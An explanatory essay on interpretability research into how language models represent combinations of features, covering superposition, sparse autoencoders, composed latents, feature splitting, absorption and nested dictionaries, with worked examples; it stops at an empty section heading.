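# Compositional and Context-Dependent Features in Language Models

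## Features, dictionaries and what it means to exist only in combination

Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Researchers often describe a language model's internal state as a list of active features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents and can use, such as the text being in French or the sentence mentioning a dog. The list is convenient because a person can check its entries one at a time, but it leaves out how the features combine. "The dog bit the postman" and "the postman bit the dog" both involve a dog, a postman and biting, so the list could easily be identical for both. How much of what a model represents lies in such combinations, and how often the plain list is good enough anyway, are empirical questions.

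### What a language model computes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. An early article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the Anthropic interpretability team's website, describes the standard design as a repeating block of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Each layer reads from the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, and adds its output back to it. The attention layer moves information between positions, so the vector at "shovel" in "yellow shovel" can include information about "yellow". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, a basic kind of neural network, works on one position at a time. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation.

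Most of this arithmetic is linear, meaning that the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of the two outputs. A purely linear network could therefore respond to a combination only by adding its responses to the parts. Any other response requires a nonlinear step. MLP layers contain one, commonly the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Attention layers are also nonlinear, in the scores that set how much one position takes from another.

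### Features as directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the list of features a geometric form, which they call the linear representation hypothesis. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. If feature 1 is present with strength x₁ and feature 2 with strength x₂, the activation is

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

where W₁ and W₂ are the two directions. The familiar illustration comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Working out whether a text is in French may take a very complicated, nonlinear computation. The hypothesis covers only the last step, from the features to the activation.

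Elhage and colleagues note that, under this definition, whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. Suppose a model has a separate direction for red squares. If the features are "red" and "square", the representation is not linear, because the two together produce something other than their sum. If "red square" is also counted as a feature, the same representation is linear. The hypothesis therefore can't settle, on its own, which combinations have their own directions.

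Chris Olah, who co-wrote that paper, later narrowed the definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The original wording had combined two claims, that each feature is one-dimensional and that features behave linearly. Olah regards linear behaviour as the more fundamental claim. By this he means that features add up when they occur together, and that a feature's vector grows longer but keeps its direction as the feature becomes more intense.

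A vector of 1,000 numbers has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, because reading one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature that overlaps with it. If features are sparse, meaning only a few are active on any one input, the interference is usually small, and a nonlinear step can filter it out.

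In the smallest example in *Toy Models of Superposition*, two features share a single dimension, with directions +1 and −1, so the model stores the number h = x₁ − x₂. It reads the first feature back as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If only the first is on, h is 1 and the readings are 1 and 0, both correct. If only the second is on, h is −1 and the readings are 0 and 1, again correct. If both are on, h is 0 and both readings are 0, so the model fails only when the features occur together. This almost never matters when the features are rare enough. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that the share of each feature's variance that the ReLU reading recovers approaches 100% as the features get sparser, while no linear reading can recover more than half.

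How far real language models rely on superposition is still uncertain, despite the idea's popularity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still lists it as a hypothesis. The idea was motivated by the observation that single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In a small model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. But Shi and colleagues point out that neurons could also be polysemantic if a model's features were perfectly perpendicular to each other but not aligned with individual neurons. Bricken and colleagues give another possible cause, using an example with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different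 next token. The model's average loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of sparse features, it should be possible to recover the features from a large pile of activations. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rebuild an activation as a sum of few entries from a large dictionary. These entries are latents. Each has a rule for when it fires and a direction that it adds. Bricken and colleagues set it up as follows. The encoder computes a strength for every latent i from the activation x:

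fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)ᵢ

Here Wₑ is a matrix of learned weights, and b_d and bₑ are learned offsets. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that fired:

x̂ = b_d + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i. Training minimises a loss with two terms,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

Minimizing the squared error makes the copy more accurate. The second term, an L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the latents, so minimizing it pushes most strengths to zero. λ sets the weight of this penalty. Bricken and colleagues trained such dictionaries, with between 512 and 131,072 latents, on 8 billion activations from the 512-neuron MLP layer of a one-layer model.

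Much of the literature calls the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) "features". It is safer to call them "latents" and to keep "feature" for what the model itself uses. Latents are products of the SAE's training, and Bricken and colleagues officially take no position on whether they match anything the model uses. The SAE's loss rewards reconstructing an activation accurately from few latents, regardless of what the model does with the activation afterwards. For that reason alone, a dictionary may devote a single latent, called a composed latent, to "blue square" even where the model represents "blue" and "square" separately.

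### Thorpe's coloured shapes

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe described several ways a few on-off neurons might represent shapes of different colours. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses his examples to separate two ideas that people tend to blur when they use the term "distributed representation". With four colours and four shapes, for example, there are sixteen possible coloured shapes.

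The pair code has one unit for each coloured shape, sixteen in all, and a red square switches on only the "red square" unit. The separate code has four colour units and four shape units, eight in all, and a red square switches on the "red" and "square" units.

The pair code has two advantages over the separate code, even though it looks wasteful. First, it can distinguish a red circle and a blue square from a blue circle and a red square. In the separate code, both scenes switch on the same four units, "red", "blue", "circle" and "square". Second, it lets neurons in the next layer respond to combinations that they couldn't pick out from the separate code. Olah's example is a neuron that should fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. With the pair code, the neuron can do this by giving positive weights to the two wanted units. With the separate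 code, no choice of weights works. To fire for both wanted shapes, the neuron would need the weights for "black" and "circle" to add up to more than its threshold, and the same for "white" and "triangle", so the four weights together would exceed twice the threshold. To not fire for black triangles or white circles, it would need the weights for each of those pairs to add up to no more than the threshold, so the same four weights together could not exceed twice the threshold.

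Suppose a researcher tests whether a model represents "red" by training a linear probe, a weighted sum of the units with weights fitted to predict whether the stimulus is red. On the separate code, the probe puts its weight on the "red" unit. On the pair code, it puts equal weight on "red circle", "red square" and the other two red units, exactly one of which is on whenever the stimulus is red. The probe is right every time on both codes, so a perfect score cannot show which code the model uses. But the pair code has no unit for red alone, and Olah thinks it should not be described as having a "red" feature.

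Testing the probe on a combination it was not trained on would distinguish the two codes. Suppose the probe is trained on red circles, red triangles and red stars, along with shapes in other colours, and then tested on a red square. With the separate code, the probe works because the "red" unit is active. With the pair code, it fails because the only active unit is the one for red squares, and training gave the probe no reason to put a positive weight on that unit.

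Probes can miss features that exist, as well as detect ones that don't. *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, a 2026 paper on compositional generalisation, reports simulations in which the true features are known because the researchers built them in. With 10,000 features in superposition, linear probes recovered almost nothing (a score below 0.1 for agreement with the true features), although every feature had its own direction. A nonlinear search that knew the true directions scored at least 0.83 at every scale, on combinations outside the training data. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale and put a successful probe near the bottom. Claims near the top require intervening on the feature and measuring how the model's behaviour changes.

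### Why composition and superposition compete

Thorpe's list includes a third code, which uses only four units. Four on-off units have sixteen possible patterns, and each coloured shape is assigned one of them, as in a numbering scheme. Olah regards this as superposition at its maximum. Olah argues that it is a mistake to order the codes by size (sixteen units, eight, four) and call each more distributed than the last, because the two smaller codes save units in different ways. The eight-unit code saves them by composition, describing a thing through independent parts. The four-unit code saves them by packing, and packing that tightly requires treating every coloured shape as an unrelated item, as the sixteen-unit code does. A linear probe on the four-unit code can't pick out most colours or shapes.

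Features can't be both freely combined and densely packed, because each combination needs its own pattern of unit activity. With m on-off units there are 2^m patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2^n patterns, so n can't exceed m. If the features never combine, the same m units can represent 2^m of them.

Language presumably sits in between, since a sentence involves several features but nowhere near all of them. If at most three of 1,000 features are ever active together, there are about 167 million possible combinations, and 28 on-off units have enough patterns to represent them all. If the features could combine freely, this would take 1,000 units. The code can store more features by using the patterns that the missing combinations would have needed. Thorpe's remaining code does something like this, with two units that jointly mean "green" and two others that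 jointly mean "square".

A layer can represent features that a linear probe cannot read back. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate linear representation (the activation is a sum of feature directions) from linear accessibility (a linear probe can read each feature back). Let m now be the number of features and k the number active at once. A width that grows like k·log(m/k) is enough for a nonlinear decoder, but linear probes need a width that grows almost like k²·log m. Going from ten simultaneous features to twenty thus roughly doubles the necessary width for a nonlinear decoder and roughly quadruples it for linear probes. Adding an offset and an activation function to the probe, which gives it the form of a neuron in an MLP layer, does not help much. These widths are for guarantees that cover every possible combination of k features,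 so a model that is right only on the combinations it commonly meets could manage with less. With either kind of decoder, the necessary width grows much faster with the number of features active at once than with the total number of features.

### Four things that "exists only in combination" can mean

The phrase covers at least four situations, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

In the weakest sense, a combination is just the sum of its parts, so "yellow shovel" is present whenever "yellow" and "shovel" are both active. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) calls this the "bag of features" model. It predicts that whatever represents the parts is still present in the whole. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this by putting up to five adjectives in front of a noun, in 200 series of phrases, and comparing which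 SAE latents fired on the noun. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the noun's latents should have stayed on. Typically between 20% and 60% of them switched off, and more did as adjectives were added. In a synthetic setting with known features, sufficiently wide SAEs passed the same test. The results are good evidence that a list of active latents can't be read as a simple union of properties, but weaker evidence about the underlying model. The count treats a latent as either on or off, most of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers were close to zero at the noun rather than strongly suppressed, and the losses may be due to the SAE's dictionary.

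A second possibility is that a conjunction has its own direction. A "red square" direction would be active only for red squares, in addition to whatever "red" and "square" contribute. Finding an SAE latent that fires only on red squares does not establish this, since the sparsity penalty could have produced a composed latent. That would take evidence from the activations themselves, or from changing that direction alone and observing the model's behavior. There is also a theoretical reason to expect such directions to be uncommon. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, imagine someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person sees a tree alone and has to add a correction ("nosidewalk"), which cancels the saving. Their argument assumes the linear representation hypothesis, so it isn't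 independent evidence for that hypothesis.

Representing relations between items takes more than representing which items are present. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a scene with a duck and a capybara. Adding a duck vector to a capybara vector represents the pair, but the sum is the same whether the duck sits on the capybara or the capybara sits on the duck. A conjunction unit for "duck and capybara" would not distinguish the two scenes either, since both animals are present in each. The model also has to represent who is where, or who has what, which researchers call binding. Testing for binding requires pairs of inputs with the same items in different arrangements, such as "Ann has the key, Bob has the map" and "Ann has the map, Bob has the key."

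The last sense concerns behaviour. Two features can add linearly in an activation and still have a joint effect on behaviour that differs from the sum of their separate effects, because the later layers are nonlinear. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, stress that an SAE's linear decoder does not guarantee that these effects add. They take the strongest latents on a prompt, delete the contributions of some, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. They then run the remaining layers and record a number g that measures the behaviour. Detecting a joint effect of this kind requires intervening on each feature separately and on both together.

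### Measuring an interaction

For two features this takes four runs, and the interaction is

g(both) − g(first) − g(second) + g(neither)

Suppose g measures how strongly the model favours a certain answer, and it is 0 with neither feature present, 1 with either feature alone, and 5 with both. If the separate effects simply added up, g would be 2 with both features present. The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't explain, which here is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3. It can also be negative, as when the features are redundant. If either feature alone raises g to 1 and adding the other changes nothing, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Ma and colleagues prove that if the remaining layers act on g as a linear function plus a constant, every interaction is zero.

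The measured interaction between two features depends on what else is active. The same pair may interact in one context and not in another, which is why Ma and colleagues average over many contexts. The measurement also depends on the scale of g, so a reported interaction means little unless the scale is given. If the odds of an answer are 1 with neither feature, 2 with either one alone and 4 with both, the interaction measured in odds is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. Measured in log odds, it is zero, because each feature doubles the odds whether or not the other is present.

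The same arithmetic also works on activations, where it can distinguish Thorpe's two codes, which the linear probe could not do. The calculation adds the activations for a red square and a blue circle, then subtracts those for a red circle and a blue square. In the separate code, the result is zero because "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" are each added once and subtracted once. In the pair code, the four stimuli use four different units, so nothing cancels. In a real language model, a nonzero result would be a reason to suspect a direction for the conjunction, but not a reason to think that later layers use it.

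## Why sparse dictionaries store combinations as single entries

A small calculation shows how strongly an SAE's loss favours composed latents such as "blue square".

Suppose "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and a blue square switches both on at strength 1. An SAE can reconstruct this activation exactly from two latents, each at strength 1, which adds 2 to the L1 penalty. It can also reconstruct it exactly from one composed latent that points halfway between the two directions. The sum of two perpendicular unit vectors has length √2, so the composed latent needs a strength of about 1.41 and adds 29% less to the penalty. This comparison assumes that every latent's direction has length 1. SAE training normally enforces this, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by using longer directions and smaller strengths. Many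 newer SAEs have no L1 penalty and instead cap the number of latents that fire. With the composed latent, a blue square uses up one of the allowed latents instead of two.

The saving disappears if "blue" and "square" fire alongside "blue square", so the encoder has to keep them off, which it can do with one ReLU step. Let b and s be the strengths of the blue and square features, each 0 or 1. A latent that computes ReLU(b − s) fires for blue things that aren't square, ReLU(s − b) fires for square things that aren't blue, and ReLU(b + s − 1) fires only for blue squares. Someone who looked at examples for the first latent would probably label it "blue" without noticing that it doesn't fire for blue squares.

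Composed latents also have drawbacks. They take up space in the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. Six latents cover the separate features, but covering every combination takes nine. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the numbers are 200 and 10,000. A composed latent also fixes the ratio between its parts. If something is blue at strength 1 but square only at strength 0.5, the composed latent alone leaves a squared error of at least 0.125. So composed latents should be most common in large dictionaries, for combinations that occur often and in steady proportions.

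### A toy model and an objection to it

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training finds these lower-penalty solutions in the smallest possible case, equivalent to two colours and two shapes, with one of each in every data point. The toy model had a hidden layer of two numbers. It stored the two colours at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of the other. The SAEs trained on this layer mostly learned the diagonals, which stand for the four coloured shapes, over almost the whole range of learning rates and penalty weights. In one set of five runs, only one SAE found even a single true feature.

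Readers of the post objected that the data favoured the diagonals. In the first experiment colour and shape always had equal strength, so every activation lay on a diagonal, and nothing in the SAE's training data distinguished the original axes. Anders accepted this, but in a second experiment, where the strengths varied independently, the SAEs found the diagonals even more cleanly. The diagonals still have a slight advantage there because their total activation is lower on average. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average total is about 0.94 for the diagonals and 1 for the true features. The diagonal latents would also be misleading, because to rebuild a strong red with a weak square, the SAE would have to add some "red circle" to "red square" with no circle present.

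In a third experiment, features appeared on their own 75% of the time. With a dictionary of four latents, this gives the true features a clearly lower loss than composed ones (about 0.63 against 0.77), and more of the SAEs learned them, though not reliably. Training probably got stuck in the runs that still produced composed latents. One reader had already noticed that many of the runs were poor solutions even by their own loss.

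The result is little more than an existence proof. Two colours and two shapes make four combinations, as many as there are individual features, which is unusual. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to go back to representing individual features when there are many colours and shapes, except for pairs that nearly always occur together.

### Feature splitting

In real language models, a dictionary's latents get more specific as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. One of their examples is base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters and digits. A dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of it. A dictionary of 4,096 had three. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third looked arbitrary until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it fired on base64 that encodes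 ordinary text. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 latents.

A split like this can reflect a real difference in what the model predicts. The digit latent promotes much the same next tokens as the letter latent, but gives far less weight to digits. This is probably because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit.

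Many of the narrower latents are context-specific, meaning they respond to a particular token in a particular kind of text. The smallest dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which raised the probability of words like "denominator" and "theorem". The largest had separate latents for "the" in machine learning (followed by "dataset" or "classifier"), in abstract algebra ("quotient", "subgroup") and in the physics of gravitation ("Lagrangian", "spacetime").

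Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model itself has such narrow features, packed closely together, and that a small dictionary summarises them. But the model could instead have one feature for "the" and others for the subfields, and the larger dictionary could use its extra entries for composed latents for the pairings. The different predictions don't distinguish these explanations, because separate features for "the" and "abstract algebra" would together make "subgroup" more likely too. The latents did not form a tree, which may be slight evidence for composition. Some of the refined latents descended from several broader ones, as a composed latent should. *Priors in Time* (2025) offers another explanation, that standard SAEs are built on assumptions about the sequence of activations that don't fit how text develops over time, and that this mismatch can itself cause splitting.

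Splitting a broad feature into several latents does little harm when the latents still cover the feature and a researcher can find all of them. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary with two latents for tokens that start with L, one for uppercase and one for lowercase. Anyone who wants "starts with L" can use both, and the separate latents are more useful for some purposes. Chanin and colleagues detect such splits by training probes on one latent, then two, then three. If an extra latent clearly improves the probe, they count the feature as split.

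Splitting a broad feature into narrower latents is worse when there are many of them and the broad feature is the one that matters. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. If the model uses "punctuation mark" as a feature, the dictionary no longer has an entry for it, only a component shared by the directions of the narrower latents. A sparse autoencoder with unlimited space could give every distinct activation its own latent. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one latent active at a time, but researchers would learn nothing from it about how the activations are built.

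### Stitching

A larger dictionary could contain information that the smaller one missed, or the same information divided differently. Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to distinguish these cases. They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They then inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent is "novel" because it adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. A latent that raises the error is a "reconstruction latent", which duplicates information already in the smaller SAE and can replace its counterparts there.

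There are too many combinations to test them all, so Leask and colleagues classified the latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For GPT-2, they counted a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were missing from the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smallest SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3 to it. Adding all of the missing latents to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and random variation between training runs can't fully explain the gap, because 94% of latents had a counterpart in another SAE of the same size.

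Swapping in the reconstruction latents mostly made the SAE sparser. Some of these latents were splits of one broad latent, but others closely resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggests composition. The 0.7 similarity threshold is poorly suited to finding compositional latents. An even mix of two perpendicular directions has a similarity of 0.71 to each, so it barely counts as a reconstruction latent, and an even mix of three has a similarity of 0.58 and counts as novel. Mixes can't have been counted as novel very often, though, because latents below the threshold tended to reduce the error.

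A small dictionary without such composed latents has to represent combinations by firing several latents together. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom observed this in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, where latents fired together in clusters, especially in small SAEs. Latents within a cluster acted compositionally, although most could still be interpreted individually.

### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues tested whether the latents of a large dictionary are atomic by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the first one's directions. The meta-SAE rebuilds each latent's direction as a sum of "meta-latents". For a GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents, they gave the meta-SAE only 2,304 meta-latents, so that it would have to learn parts that many latents share. It used about four meta-latents per latent on average.

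The best-known example is the latent for Albert Einstein, which decomposes into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents of a latent for rugby include sports activities, sports leagues, references to Ireland, and words starting with R. These meta-latents cover both meaning and spelling, as one might expect at a layer that has to represent both.

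Leask and colleagues checked the decompositions by giving GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asking which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. This is decent evidence that the meta-latents are related to the latent they make up. The test isn't demanding, though, because the four wrong answers were random latents, and an incomplete description is enough to tell a latent for Einstein from a random one.

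The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, the best four out of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of another random direction. Trained meta-latents would do somewhat better on random data, but nowhere near 55%, so the directions clearly share parts.

The other 45% limits what one can conclude about any single latent. Some of it may be shared parts that the meta-SAE had no room for, and some may be noise from training. Some may also be specific to the latent, which in Einstein's case could be what distinguishes him from other famous German scientists. So the numbers support only the claim that the direction of a typical latent in a large dictionary has a substantial shared part, which an explanation that treats the latent as indivisible leaves out. They don't support "Einstein = scientist + German + famous", or the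 claim that GPT-2 has no separate feature for Einstein.

The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size, and replacing each meta-latent's direction with that of its nearest ordinary latent made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of atomic entries, and they advise choosing the size to suit the task. They studied two small models and no very large SAEs, and their methods don't show whether the latents at any size are the units the model itself uses.

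### Feature absorption

A composed latent for "blue square" takes up an extra entry in the dictionary. When one feature implies another, an SAE can reduce the number of active latents by the same amount without adding any entries. For example, the token "short" starts with S, but so do many other tokens. Chanin and colleagues call this a hierarchy, with "starts with S" as the parent and "short" as the child. They found that an SAE can include the parent's direction in the child's latent and stop firing the parent's latent on the child, which is called feature absorption.

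Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with four latents on a toy model with four features, whose directions were perpendicular and had length 1. The first feature was on 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then made the second feature occur only together with the first, still 5% of the time. After training, the latent for the first feature fired only when the second was absent, and the latent for the second pointed in the direction of both features added together. The other two latents were unaffected.

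Their proof shows why training leads there. Let p be the parent's direction, c the child's, and δ the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The child's latent adds c + δp, and the parent's latent fires at strength 1 − δ when the child is present. The reconstruction is then

(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

which is exact for every δ. The two strengths add up to 2 − δ, so more absorption always means a smaller penalty. Inputs with only the parent look the same as before. Since the child never occurs alone, the child's latent never adds the parent's direction by mistake.

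In the proof, the child latent's direction can grow longer as δ increases. If all directions must have length 1, the total still falls steadily as δ increases, but under full absorption it is 1.41 instead of 1, the same as for the blue square.

Absorption can also occur when the hierarchy is imperfect. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 whenever both were present. When the parent's strength varied a little, its latent fired weakly on the child as a correction, at 0.22 when the parent had its usual strength of 1 and not at all when that strength fell to 0.75. Chanin and colleagues call these cases partial absorption. They also saw absorption in a toy SAE that capped the number of active latents instead of using an L1 penalty.

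### "Starts with S" and "short"

Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs that Google DeepMind had released. They gave the model prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and studied the activation at the word in question. They used a linear probe on the activations as their reference for the direction that encodes each letter.

In one SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 looked like a detector for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines how often the latent is right when it fires with how many of the relevant tokens it fires on, was 0.81 out of 1. Yet it did not fire on "short", although the model can spell that word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction has a component along the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as large as latent 6510's. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as latent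 6510 normally does, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S".

To find out whether the model relies on that contribution, they switched off one latent at a time and measured how much the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the average for the other letters. They kept the SAE's reconstruction error in place so that nothing else changed. Switching off latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while every other latent's effect was well below 0.5. That result by itself could mean only that the model needs to know which word it is spelling, so they removed the "starts with S" part from latent 1085's direction and repeated the test. Switching the latent off then made no significant difference, which suggests that the rest of its direction contributes little to the answer.

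This is strong evidence about one latent and one word. To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues counted the tokens that the probe classifies correctly while all of the main letter latents are inactive and a single other latent, partly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect. They found cases in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma and their own for two other small models. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low because it misses partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, because attention has already moved the information about the letter to the position of the answer.

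Absorption is harder to deal with than a clean split because the exceptions follow no rule a person would guess. Bussmann and colleagues show one such exception developing in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fires on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, it no longer fires on "Lily", which now has its own latent. Someone who only saw the larger dictionary could conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a female name. Absorption may also explain some of the cases where Bolik and colleagues saw noun latents switch off when they added adjectives, since a latent for "yellow shovel" could include the direction for "shovel".

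### Nested dictionaries

If absorption and composition come from the loss, a different loss might prevent them. Another approach keeps the loss and adds terms for pairs of latents to the decoder. Bussmann and colleagues changed the loss by training Matryoshka SAEs, which contain nested dictionaries. For Gemma 2 2B, they used 65,536 latents in a fixed order, with five dictionaries containing the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents, and the loss adds up the five reconstruction errors.

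Suppose that "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" comes much later. If the "starts with S" latent did not fire on "short", the smallest dictionary would fail to represent the first letter and its error would rise. So the latent fires, and there is no benefit to encoding the letter again in the later "short" latent. The same reasoning applies to "blue square" if "blue" and "square" both come early. But when a general latent and a specific one first appear at the same level, the loss does not favor keeping them separate.

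Bussmann and colleagues compared nested SAEs with standard ones that they matched for training data and size, at an average of 40 active latents per token:

| Measure | Standard SAE | Nested SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on the first-letter task | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of the activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Composed latents also seem less common in the nested SAE. In a separate comparison, a meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the standard SAE's directions and 42% in the nested SAE's.

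The reduction in absorption is large compared with the drop of two percentage points in reconstruction and the roughly 50% increase in training time. But when Bussmann and colleagues gave the larger dictionaries more weight in the loss, reconstruction improved and absorption got worse. The benefits also didn't carry over to a model trained on chess games, where the correct features are known from the board. The nested SAEs did about as well as the others on that model when few latents were active, and somewhat worse when many were. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also describes nesting as an improvement that leaves some problems unsolved. A meta-SAE still explains 42% of the directions, so they may share parts.

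### Penalising latents that come apart

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, turned the meta-SAE from a diagnostic tool into part of the training. A small meta-SAE trains alongside the main one and keeps learning to rebuild its directions. The main SAE pays a penalty for every latent that the meta-SAE rebuilds well. If dᵢ is a latent's direction and d̂ᵢ is the meta-SAE's copy, the penalty for that latent is

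exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

which is 1 for a perfect copy and close to 0 for a bad one. The constant σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the copy gets worse. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE and five for the meta-SAE, so the main SAE has to keep moving its directions away from whatever the meta-SAE has learned.

On GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents, the best setting reduced the average correlation between the firing of different latents by 7.5%. Levinson also had a language model score how well a written description of each latent separates real examples from altered ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average score rose by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248, but the reconstruction error grew by 9.3%. Running the language model on the SAE's reconstructions raised its prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary SAE.

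These gains are small, and the examples make it doubtful that they measure atomicity. An ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", while the SAE with the penalty had two, one for "too hot" and one for "me too". A latent for "let" became three, for suggestions ("let's go"), changes of topic ("let me now turn to") and permission. These distinctions are useful, but they separate the meanings of a word rather than splitting a combination like "blue square" into "blue" and "square", and they look a lot like ordinary feature splitting. The new latents were also no easier to describe. The original "too" latent scored 0.727 on the description test, and the two that replaced it scored 0.681 and 0.174. Levinson argues that a latent which corresponds to several new ones must have been a blend, but an ordinary split would produce the same pattern.

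The strongest penalty Levinson tried backfired, raising the correlation between latents by 2.6% to 3.8% and the reconstruction error by 13% to 20%. He attributes this to the penalty forcing directions apart even when their similarity reflects real structure in the data. On Gemma 2 9B, where training had not fully converged, the setting that worked best on GPT-2 improved the description score by 8.6% but had small and mixed effects on correlation. If a model's features lie in tight clusters, as Bricken and colleagues conjecture, a penalty on shared structure will push latents away from the features they are supposed to match.

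## Features that need several directions, and decoders with interaction terms

The dictionaries described so far give every latent a single direction, but some features may need more than one. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at the rightmost point. Tuesday and Sunday then have the same horizontal coordinate, about 0.62. The vertical coordinate differs for every day, but it puts Thursday between Monday and Tuesday, so recovering the order of the week requires both coordinates.

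Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for such features in real models. Any two ordinary features can be plotted in a plane, so they needed a rule for telling whether a plane contains one feature or two. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. They give the latitude and longitude of places as an example of independent parts, and dog breeds, if each breed has its own direction, as an example of parts that never occur together.

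Real data rarely meets either condition exactly, so two tests measure how close it comes. The test for independence rotates the plane through all angles, estimates the mutual information at each (how many bits one coordinate reveals about the other), and takes the lowest value as the score. The test for parts that never occur together searches for the line with the largest share of points in a narrow band around it, and uses that share as the score. For the days of the week in GPT-2 Small, the lowest mutual information was 0.95 bits and the best band contained 47.5% of the points. By both scores, this feature is less reducible than a typical group of latents.

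### Circles in the dictionary

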